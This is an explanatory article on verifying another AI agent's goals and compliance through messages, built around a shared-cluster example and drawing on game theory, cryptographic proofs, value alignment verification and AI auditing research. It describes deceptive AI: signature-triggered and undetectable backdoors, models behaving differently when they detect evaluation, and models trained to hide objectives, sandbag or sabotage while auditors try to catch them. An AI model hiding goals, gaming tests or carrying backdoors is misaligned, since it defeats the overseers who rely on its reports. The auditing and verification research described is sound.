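# Verifying another AI system's goals and compliance through communication channels

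## What does it mean for one AI to check another through a channel?

One AI system verifies another when it establishes, with enough confidence to rely on the result, that the other did what it reports, runs the program it discloses, or pursues the goals it professes. When the two systems have different owners and can only exchange messages, neither can open the other's hardware or read its memory, so each learns about the other only from text or data that the other chose to send.

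The question has roots in game theory, cryptography and informal debate about future AI. In *trade or merge?*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) suggested that two AIs that want to cooperate face a choice like the one two companies face between a contract and a merger. He expected AIs to lean towards merging, partly because he thought it would be easier to check a jointly built successor during its construction than to verify what source code an existing AI runs. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research field to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, with trust and deception among its central difficulties.

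Since then, companies have begun to deploy agents that deal with other people's agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent that process a patient's claim together. Each has to confirm that the other really represents the organisation it names, and the paper proposes extending existing web login standards to do this. It also says that such mutual authentication lets agents trust each other's intentions. That claim is too strong, because authentication confirms whom the insurer's agent represents but doesn't ensure that the agent will keep its word.

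### An agreement to share a cluster

Suppose that two agents, A and B, work for different owners who rent a computing cluster together. Each agent promises to use only its half. A is the agent that checks, and B is the agent whose conduct A wants to check. In every period each of them either keeps the promise or breaks it by running extra jobs on the other's machines. The table gives the value of a period to each owner, A's first. (Assume for now that every message arrives; lost messages make even the conclusion of an agreement difficult.)

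| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A keeps the agreement, B earns 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If A breaks it, B earns 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. B therefore earns more by breaking it in either case, and the same holds for A. If both agents follow this reasoning, each earns 1, when each could have earned 3 if both had kept the agreement.

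Now suppose B sends the message "I will stay in my half" before the period starts. Game theorists call such a message cheap talk, because B loses nothing by sending it and it can be false. The message doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so B still gains by breaking the agreement. A also learns nothing about B's plans from it. B would like A to keep the agreement whatever B itself intends (B gets 5 rather than 1 if it breaks the agreement, and 3 rather than 0 if it keeps it), so an honest B and a dishonest B would send the same message. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the players in this game already know everything relevant, and better communication cannot help them. A promise by one player to keep the agreement if and only if the other does would help, provided that something makes the promise binding. The other player would then get 3 by keeping the agreement and 1 by breaking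 it.

Talk can work well in other games. If A and B only had to settle which half each of them takes, a one-line announcement would be enough, since neither gains by misleading the other. Lecture notes on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare show that when sender and receiver have the same interests, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything. They also show that when the two have exactly opposed interests, every equilibrium has the same payoffs as one in which the receiver ignores the messages.

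*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases in between. Its model covers private information rather than promises, but it fits a related problem on the cluster. Suppose B knows what share θ of the machines its work deserves, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and A then decides how much to cede. A wants to cede exactly θ. B wants a little more, θ + b, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred share. B cannot credibly report θ itself, because A would expect it to exaggerate. In equilibrium, B reports only which of several intervals θ falls into. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates the maximum number of intervals as the largest integer N for which 2bN(N − 1) < 1.

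With b = 0.01, B can convey seven grades of need. With b = 0.1, it can convey two, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". Once b reaches 0.25, N falls to 1 and A learns nothing. More bandwidth would not change these figures, because they depend only on the conflict of interest. For any b, there is also an equilibrium in which A ignores every message.

Present language models do not follow this theory closely. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in one-shot games that followed a round of public announcements, and found that they departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. The experimenters had assigned the announcements, so this figure does not measure how often models break promises they chose to make. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ten-round games and found that some models treat announcements as binding and others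 as cheap talk, and that the same model can be perfectly honest in one game and almost never honest in another. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested four small models with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and found that one-sentence messages raised the share of cooperative actions by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game. These games also ran for ten rounds, but the models did not know when they would end, which gives even a selfish player some reason to cooperate. A promise from such a model is therefore some evidence of what it will do, but A cannot tell from the promise how strong that evidence is.

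Repetition matters for the cluster too, since the agreement runs for many periods. If B breaches the agreement, A can break it in the next period, and the prospect of losing a long run of 3s may outweigh a single 5. But A can only respond to a breach it learns about. Verification is useful mainly because it can give B a reason to keep its promise when it would otherwise have none.

### What B can claim, and what would count as evidence

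B can offer A three kinds of assurance, and they get harder to support as they cover more of B's behaviour.

The easiest claim to support is "I did this", because it covers a finite period in the past and B can hand over records for A to test in part. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one such test for neural networks. The prover first fixes the network's weights and all the intermediate values of a calculation. The verifier then picks a random path from the output back to the input and checks that each value on it follows from the values that feed into it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a more demanding method, in which a data centre that both sides trust repeats parts of a training run.

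Both methods confirm that a particular computation took place, but the cluster agreement requires that certain computations not take place. Even a flawless proof that B ran job X in its own half does not show whether B also ran job Y in A's half. To rule that out, B would need a record that accounts for every machine, and A would need reason to believe the record is complete. A may notice that its own machines have slowed down, but that evidence comes from A's own observation rather than from the channel.

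B makes a larger claim if it says, "This is the program I run." If A had B's program and knew that it was the one in use, A could run a copy to see what B would do in situations that have not come up yet. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes a commercial version of this problem, in which a customer who reaches a model only over the internet wants to know that the provider has not swapped in a cheaper one. The provider can publish a fingerprint of the model and attach to each answer a proof that a model with that fingerprint produced it. This verifies the answers the customer receives, but it does not rule out a second program running alongside the first, which is what A is worried about.

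B may also claim "this is what I want". B's goals here are what B would choose across all situations, including those that nobody has observed. B's answers to questions, its past choices and, if A can obtain it, its program are all evidence about this claim, but none of them settles it. Dafoe and colleagues consider it generally implausible to learn an agent's strategy from its behaviour alone, because there are too many possible strategies to search and the agent may have reason to misrepresent its own. For example, a B that keeps the agreement because it values the arrangement would behave the same way for the first hundred periods as a B that is waiting for a later period in which A's half is worth 500 instead of 5.

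A can often manage without knowing B's goals. If A can check B's compliance every period and respond in time, B's reasons for complying matter little. Goals become important when A cannot detect a breach or detects it too late, or when B would gain so much from a single breach that it wouldn't mind ending the agreement. The second B is dangerous for that last reason.

### Checking a system that someone else operates

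In *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, Trager (2025) distinguishes two kinds of verification. In the first, which is what computer scientists usually mean by the term, developers check whether they correctly built a system that they control. In the second, which Trager calls remote system verification, someone else controls the system and may be trying to signal to the verifier that it has certain properties. Trager says that remote system verification adds further technical challenges to those of the first kind.

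On the cluster, B's owner can pause B, copy it, feed it the same input a thousand times and inspect its memory, but A can do none of this. Even if the owner does all of it thoroughly and becomes certain that B will stay in its half, the owner has no direct way to pass that certainty on to A. A receives only a message reporting that the tests went well, which a dishonest owner could send just as easily.

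A could ask the company that rents out the cluster, which presumably meters every machine. Trager suggests that compute providers could act as intermediaries, much as financial institutions do in their field. This is probably the easiest solution if both owners trust the company. If they don't, or if each agent runs on its own hardware, A must still rely on B's messages.

### Proofs from an untrusted party

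Cryptographers have studied this problem through interactive proofs, which *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) traces to 1985 work by Goldwasser and colleagues. The prover makes a claim and supports it, and the verifier decides whether to accept it. On the cluster, B is the prover and A is the verifier. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) defines the setting as one with a weak verifier and a powerful prover, so A doesn't need to match B's computing power to check B's work.

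*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) explains the idea with a business that stores its data with a cloud provider and asks the provider to run a program on the data. The business keeps a small secret summary of the data. After the provider returns a result, the business sends it a series of challenges. A provider that lied about the result cannot prepare for them because it does not know which challenge comes next.

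Such a procedure needs two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts with high probability. If B stayed in its half, A will almost never accuse it wrongly.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover tries. If B strayed, no clever set of answers will save it, except by rare luck.

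The two kinds of error harm A by different amounts. A false alarm may end a good agreement and reduce A's payoff from 3 per period to 1, while a false acceptance leaves A with 0 for as long as the deception lasts.

The soundness of a simple spot check depends on how much of the record is false, so spot checks tend to catch widespread cheating but usually miss rare cheating. Suppose B submits a record of 1,000 steps and A re-runs 60 of them at random. If 50 steps are false, A has about a 4% chance of missing them all. If only one step is false, A has a 94% chance of missing it, and one false step may be all B needs. Interactive proofs avoid this problem by having the prover answer questions about an encoded form of the whole computation, in which a single false step causes errors in a large share of the possible answers.

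Many practical schemes are what cryptographers call arguments, which are sound only against a prover that lacks the computing power to break the underlying cryptography. Also, as Thaler points out, a transcript of an interactive proof need not persuade a third party, who cannot know whether the prover saw the challenges in advance. A's log of the exchange may therefore be of little use if B's owner disputes A's verdict.

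The last tool is the hash commitment, a short string computed from a file. Balan and colleagues name the two properties it must have: the string discloses nothing about the contents (hiding), and nobody can later pass off different contents as the original (binding). Before a period begins, B could combine its job schedule with random data and send A the hash of the result. The random data prevents A from guessing the schedule and checking the guess against the hash. Afterwards, B reveals the schedule and the random data, and A recomputes the hash. If B has changed even one line of the schedule, the hashes will not match.

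A hash commitment stops B from changing the schedule it submitted, but B can still submit one schedule and run another. This differs from game theory, where a "commitment" is a promise that its maker cannot easily break. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* notes that its own method cannot guarantee that the commitment matches the real record of the computation, because the party under suspicion produces it. This is why the random-path test has to follow the commitment.

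All of these tools require a statement that a computation can confirm or refute, such as "this program, given this input, returns this output". The owners could make "I used only my half" that precise if they agreed on which machines make up a half and which logs count. It is much less clear how they would do the same for "I want to share the cluster fairly".

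## Can an agent's goals be established from its answers and behaviour?

Under favourable conditions, A can find out whether B's goals are acceptable by asking a handful of questions. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) worked out when this is possible. They wanted a short, fixed test that every agent with acceptable goals would pass and every other agent would fail.

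Here, a reward function represents an agent's goals by giving each situation a score. An agent is called rational if it always picks an action that leads to the highest total score. B's reward function can differ from A's, as long as every course of action that is best by B's function is also best by A's.

The test is short because Brown and colleagues assume that the score is a weighted sum of features that both sides know. If B prefers one course of events to another, the preferred one must have the larger weighted sum, which rules out half of the weights B might have. The remaining weights form a half-space, which is the region on one side of a line when there are two features, or of a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent when there are more. Each further answer can rule out more of the remaining weights.

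### Two questions for the cluster

Suppose B cares about two features of a period: the value v that its owner gets, and whether B intruded on A's half (i = 1) or not (i = 0). B's score is w₁v + w₂i. As before, v is 3 if both keep the agreement, 5 if B alone breaks it and, in the rare period that worries A, 500. To keep the example simple, treat each period on its own and ignore what a breach would do to later ones. A asks:

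1. Would you rather have a value of 3 from your own half, or nothing?
2. Would you rather have a value of 3 from your own half, or 500 by intruding on mine?

If B truthfully chooses the 3 both times, then w₁ > 0 and 3w₁ > 500w₁ + w₂. For any temptation t up to 500, intruding scores tw₁ + w₂, which is at most 500w₁ + w₂ and therefore less than 3w₁. So A needs only these two truthful answers to establish that B prefers the 3 to intruding for every temptation up to 500. The table shows three agents that A might be facing.

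| B's weights (w₁, w₂) | Honest answer to question 1 | Honest answer to question 2 | When intruding brings 5 | When intruding brings 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −600 | 3 | 3 | keeps | keeps |
| 1, −10 | 3 | 500 | keeps | breaks |
| −1, 10 | nothing | 3 | breaks | keeps |

The agent in the last row dislikes its own work and enjoys intruding. It passes question 2 because it would lose more from a value of 500 than it would gain from intruding. Only question 1 exposes it.

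A never learns the exact weights and doesn't need them. Brown and colleagues give a similar example with a robot on a small island. The robot earns 50 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 point for each step on land and 50 for each step in the water. Two preference questions were enough to verify any rational robot. If A can instead ask B to score individual situations, it needs at most as many well-chosen situations as there are features, since each answer gives one equation for the unknown weights.

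The tester also has to know what it wants. When it can't write its values down, Brown and colleagues infer them from its preferences and build the test from the inferred values. In a driving simulation with artificial testers, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one used only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

### When a few weights don't govern everything

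If A can't infer B's attitude on one matter from its attitude on another, A has to ask about each separately. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much communication this takes. In its model, N agents have M objectives, each a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the state of the world. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates of every objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi states that for some objectives and some starting beliefs, any procedure needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, however much computing power the agents have.

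For two agents, this limit is modest. Specifying a number between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 takes about 7 bits, so a thousand unrelated objectives need about 7,000 bits (less than a kilobyte), ignoring constants. The amount of communication becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is enormous, for example if every possible state of a large system has its own objective. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is inherently intractable, but that follows only if human values are that numerous and that unrelated to each other.

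Different starting beliefs may be a bigger problem. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, cites Aaronson's 2005 result that two agents with the same starting beliefs need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, however many states the world can be in. Without shared starting beliefs, Nayebi's procedure for two agents and one objective takes on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of states. A cluster of 300 machines, each either busy or idle, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states. Nayebi also gives a lower limit that grows in proportion to D, but it covers only procedures in which the agents first construct common beliefs and no single bit carries much evidence, so other procedures might need fewer messages.

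These limits apply to agents that report honestly and are trying to agree. They show how much harder the problem is without the structure of the driving test, but A's bigger worry is that B may lie.

### Answers from an agent with a reason to lie

Brown and colleagues tacitly assume honesty, since in their model a robot's stated preferences follow from its reward function. But a rational B with weights 1 and −10 will lie in answer to question 2, because a truthful answer would lead A to refuse the agreement or guard its half, and B would lose the chance of a 500. The test can predict B's conduct from its weights only if B is rational, but that same rationality gives B a reason to falsify its answers.

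This is the cheap-talk problem again. Asking more questions doesn't solve it, because B can answer all of them exactly as an agent with weights 1 and −600 would, with perfect consistency. A can catch B only if B makes mistakes while pretending or if lying leaves it worse off. The next section covers auditing experiments, which can test whether present language models can keep up such a pretence.

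### What a good record leaves open

A could disregard B's answers and look at its conduct. B can't fake this evidence in the same way, because if it stayed in its half, it did so whatever its motive. But real periods only test B against the temptations that actually arise. If B resists a temptation of 5 a hundred times, A can infer at most that w₂ is no greater than −2w₁. Weights of 1 and −3 satisfy this condition, as do weights of 1 and −600.

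Brown and colleagues take the general form of this problem from Ng and Russell's 2000 work on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Infinitely many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward function that gives every situation a score of zero fits all possible behaviour, because every choice then scores the same. This ambiguity matters only if some of the reward functions that fit B's record would lead B to break the agreement in future. On the cluster, some of them would lead to a breach at 500.

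A clean record also doesn't rule out the possibility that B is only waiting for the 500, because B loses nothing by waiting. If A answers any breach by breaking the agreement from then on, B earns 5 from an immediate breach and 1 in each later period, for a total of 104 over a hundred periods. If B waits, it earns 300 over the same hundred periods and still has its chance at the 500.

If B acts partly at random, no finite record of its behaviour is conclusive. Brown and colleagues prove that A can't verify an agent's exact alignment from a finite sample of its actions if A knows nothing else about it. A B that breaks the agreement at random in 1% of periods has a 37% chance of a clean record after 100 periods and a 5% chance after 300. For many purposes 5% is good enough, and A can lower it as far as it likes by watching longer, provided that B behaves in future as it did while A was watching.

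Brown and colleagues also show that if A could design artificial worlds and learn everything B would do in them, two such worlds would be enough to verify approximate alignment across an infinite family of environments with the same reward function. A can't place B in artificial worlds through a communication channel. It could place a copy of B's program in them, but the copy might notice that the world is artificial.

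### Tests that B can recognise

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, analyzes agents whose behaviour may depend on cues that they are being tested. If the tester sees B only in a finite set of situations, and two different sets of goals would produce identical behaviour in all of them but different behaviour elsewhere, then any given test record is equally likely under either set of goals. No method that uses only the record can therefore distinguish them.

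The proof is valid but doesn't establish much, because it assumes that two such sets of goals exist. Santos-Grueiro therefore calls the result conditional, not universal. Whether it matters to A depends on how likely A is to meet a deceptive B.

The first of Santos-Grueiro's two illustrations is a simulated agent that crosses lava by a safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and takes a shortcut when it doesn't. Every test layout had guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs, this agent failed 0.008% of the time and a reliably careful agent failed 0.009% of the time. When guardrails were present only half the time, the first agent's failure rate rose to 48.4% and the careful agent's to 0.024%.

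Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when a preamble announced an evaluation and a different label when it announced deployment. With the exact preambles used in training, the model gave the right label every time on new prompts. With reworded preambles, it gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of them. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore make a model respond differently when told it is being evaluated, though not reliably. The experiment provides no evidence that models learn to do this without anyone training them to.

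A more useful result for A is a limit on how much B's behaviour can differ between tests and reality. Let V be the largest difference between the two in the probability of any action or set of actions, and let I be the information, in nats, that B's cues carry about whether it is being tested (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Santos-Grueiro derives V ≤ √(2I). If the cues carry 0.005 nats, V is at most 0.1. If they identify the test with certainty, and test and reality are equally likely, I is 0.69 and the limit exceeds 1. Probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the limit then rules out no change in behaviour. A tester should therefore focus on making tests look real.

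On the cluster, A would struggle to test how B responds when A's half is worth 500. Such a period is itself the cue, so A would have to stage one convincingly enough that B took it for real, but B's owner controls what B sees.

### What A could learn from B's program

Even if B discloses the program it actually runs, A has no general method for checking whether that program has a given behavioural property. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any algorithm that does this correctly for every program, unless all programs have the property or none do.

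The proof rests on Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose A had a perfect checker for the property "will at some point run a job on A's half". For any program M and input x, A could write a new program that first runs M on x, sealed off from the cluster, and then runs a job on A's half if M stops. The new program has the property exactly when M stops on x, so A could use the checker to determine whether M stops. Since this works for every M and x, it contradicts Turing's result, and the checker can't exist.

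The same construction works for any other behavioural property. If a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property, we choose a program Q that has it and make the new program behave like Q once M stops. If the idle program has the property, we apply the argument to the opposite property.

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies this to language-model agents. A language model alone performs a limited calculation for each word it produces, but an agent that can also write and run code has the full power of a general computer. The paper gives the example of an agent that asks its computer to run one program and, if that program finishes, asks for a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe would require predicting whether the first program finishes.

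*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) notes that Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, not its text, so A can still check whether B's program is shorter than a thousand lines or contains a certain instruction. The theorem also rules out only a single method that works for all programs, so A may well be able to analyze the particular program that B sends.

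Pérez-Acle (2026) points out in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that A can confirm a breach by running the program until the breach occurs, but no amount of running can confirm that a breach will never occur. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a short program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted.

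### Finite programs can still be too hard to check

Real computers have limited memory and B's jobs have deadlines, so A can in principle check every possibility. This gets around Rice's theorem but may take far too long. Franco and Gershenson report that when an agent's context, values and running time are bounded, the safety question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, even for a checker with the agent's full description. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for them.

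Neural networks without tools are also hard to check. According to Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Agarwal showed in 2026 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a feed-forward network, in which signals pass only from input to output, satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on all its inputs. Some properties are this hard because a network's units can imitate the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", so someone can build a network that misbehaves exactly when its inputs satisfy a given logical formula. To prove that the network never misbehaves, A would have to show that no input satisfies the formula, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly for all formulas. With 300 yes-or-no inputs, there are too many combinations for A to try them all. Großmann adds that these are worst-case results, and that particular systems and properties may be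 easy to check.

Pérez-Acle's paper shows that checking a program can be much harder in the worst case than in the typical case. About 1.6% of 2.2 million randomly generated programs were unsafe, and a trial run of 128 steps caught every unsafe program whose status the simulation could establish. But a programmer can write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker will be wrong about this program if it finishes before the program's time limit. So a checker that is never wrong must, for some programs, take about as long as running them to the end. The figures for random programs give A little reassurance, because B's owner chose B's program and may have chosen it to deceive.

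### Backdoors that inspection can miss

An owner who wants to deceive A can use cryptography to hide cases in which B behaves badly. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid digital signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Suppose B's program checks every input for a signature from B's owner, follows the orders in any message with a valid one, and otherwise behaves impeccably. A could question a copy of B for years without triggering this backdoor, because A would have to forge a signature to do so.

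Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir developed this idea in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In the simple version above, A could find the signature check by reading the program. The paper also gives a stronger construction for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. To plant the backdoor, the person who trains the network draws these numbers from a slightly altered distribution. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell them from properly random ones, so A could not find out whether the network has a backdoor even with all its weights and the training data.

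The proof for this second construction does not extend to large language models. The construction also depends on who picks the random numbers used in training. If A and B chose them jointly, and A could check that the training used them, B's owner could not hide this particular backdoor.

### Programs built to be checked

All these results assume that A must give a verdict on any program B sends. In a negotiation, A can refuse any program it can't check, so it is up to B's owner to write one that A can check.

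Melo and colleagues made a version of this reply in 2025. As Gumbau Mezquita describes it, they propose restricting AI systems to finite designs that are guaranteed to halt, so that a checker can in principle examine them exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this works for a single fixed system, but objects that a system able to rewrite itself may become a different one after the check. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no algorithm can certify all finite configurations at once or determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite.

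That is a good objection to a certificate meant to be permanent. It is much weaker if B agrees not to run a new version until A has checked it, because each check then covers one fixed program.

A program that is guaranteed to halt can still take a long time to check, so its design matters more. Pérez-Acle mentions two practical examples. The eBPF verifier, which protects the core of an operating system from faulty extensions, admits only programs that it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its safety, and the recipient only has to check the proof. Both methods reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that any checking procedure that never approves an unsafe program must also fail to approve some safe program of about the same length as the procedure. B can tolerate this because it only needs one acceptable program.

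On the cluster, B's owner could leave B's neural network unchanged and put a short program between the network and the machines. The program would pass on requests for machines in B's half and discard all others. A can check a program like this line by line. The program would still work if the network had a backdoor, because it would discard any request for A's machines, whatever prompted it.

With the filter in place, a B with weights 1 and −10 no longer endangers A's half, because the filter blocks B's request for A's machines when intruding would bring 500. A learns nothing from the filter about what B wants, and still needs to know that B runs it and has no other route to the machines.

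## What have experiments found when models are questioned about hidden goals?

If B's owner won't install a filter that A can check, A may have to ask B about its goals instead. Experiments suggest that current language models can often hide a goal when questioned. In a benchmark of 56 models with planted behaviours, an automated investigator that could only chat with the models correctly identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts.

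To test whether questioning can reveal a model's hidden goal, researchers need to know the goal in advance. If an investigator questions an ordinary model and finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the investigator missed something or there was nothing to find. Researchers therefore train a model to have a particular goal and to deny it, then give the model to investigators who don't know what the goal is. They call this an auditing game and the trained model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

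Marks and colleagues proposed the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden goal was to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that grades a language model's answers during training. If the reward model favours an irrelevant feature, a language model with this goal adds that feature whether or not it helps the user. Three of four human teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

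*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Anthropic, 2025) used a language model as the investigator, since skilled human auditors are scarce and can't play the same game twice. A single agent solved the Marks game 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The agents could also inspect the target's internal activity and search its training data. Anthropic found that these tools, which A lacks, were key to winning. In one run, an agent guessed from the internal activity that the target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by asking questions. The success rates may also be somewhat inflated, since Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game.

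### Conversation compared with other tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, the benchmark of 56 models, to find out which tools help against a wider range of targets. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and made four versions of each. The behaviours range from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from fictional documents that described it. They then collected prompts that produced confessions and trained the models to answer such prompts without revealing the behaviour. For half of the models, they used a stronger method that also penalised confessions directly.

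The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them was right. The table shows some of the results and what B's owner would have to allow before A could use the same tool.

| Tools | Success rate | What B's owner would have to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% | Conversation, and control of B's standing instructions |
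| Chat, plus reports from an automated testing program | 30.9% | Many more conversations |
| Chat, plus writing the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% | Control over how B's answers begin |
| Chat, plus making the target write the user's next message | 53.2% | Control over which side of the conversation B writes |
| Chat, plus giving the target raw text to continue | 58.0% | Use of B outside its chat format |
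| Chat, plus adjusting the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% | Access to B's internals |

The three best tools all rely on a language model's tendency to continue text. A model that has learned to refuse when asked for its secret may still complete a sentence that begins "My secret is". These tools did better than chat alone only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them.

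Researchers call these tools "black-box" because they don't require access to a model's internals. But A can't use them by sending B messages, because they require control over the text that B continues. Even the chat-only investigator could rewrite the target's standing instructions, which a rival's owner would be unlikely to allow. So 35.5% probably overestimates what the same investigator could do in A's position.

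Five tools that gave the investigator access to internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models with the stronger training against confession. The honesty adjustment often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these. In another case, a tool pointed to competitive programming, which was closely related to the planted behaviour (faking solutions to impossible coding problems), but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might therefore get more from the same tools.

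Detection rates also varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. The chat-only investigator easily found flattery, which shows up in ordinary answers. It rarely found Contextual Optimism, in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. When a tool made these models write the user's messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

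A plan to break the cluster agreement only when A's half is worth 500 is also conditional. A has the advantage of knowing which condition to ask about, but B can expect the question.

The hardest targets had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. The investigator succeeded with them only 22.2% of the time across all tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

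A should therefore not be very reassured if questioning turns up nothing. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B has a hidden goal, and that questioning would reveal such a goal 35.5% of the time. If A finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 14%. This assumes A never suspects an innocent B. If it sometimes does, the chance falls even less.

The investigator may have failed in some cases because the target model showed its planted behaviour only weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Only 7 showed their planted behaviour both in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the unmodified model. The success rates above come from the larger Llama models, which all showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original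 Llama, but any behaviour that was still faint would have been harder to find.

How readily a model talks about its behaviour matters too. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditor using only prompts was more likely to catch models that stated their planted bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. This is a problem for A, because a B that wants to deceive A has a strong reason to say nothing.

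### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a model without one. Two other experiments included such models, and their results were very different.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately do worse on a test than they can. These models hide an ability rather than a goal, but the auditor's problem is similar. One team trained five models, two of which were sandbaggers. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models.

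The first team had deliberately made the sandbaggers hard to identify. It trained them to imitate a weaker model's real answers, and it gave innocent models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. In a practice round with simpler models, the second team's prompts and transcript analysis had mostly worked. If B's owner wants to deceive A, A should expect conditions closer to the main game than to the practice round.

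In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single test question with its correct answer restored every sandbagger's full performance. But this training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues point out that error rates based on one team and so few models aren't reliable.

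Auditors did much better in the other experiment. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and compared them with two innocent versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher then classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were easy to miss among thousands of transcripts, many of which showed minor misbehaviour. None of the saboteurs was trained to conceal its sabotage, so this result shows how well an audit works against a model that isn't hiding.

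### Getting a model to confess

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed a coded instruction, and one answered as if it knew the user's gender. When the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer or made the model write the user's next message, an auditor identified the coded instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time. These methods largely failed with the secret word. Methods that read the model's internals were less effective overall. The researchers helped the auditor by telling it what kind of secret to look for, and it could get the gender right half the time by guessing.

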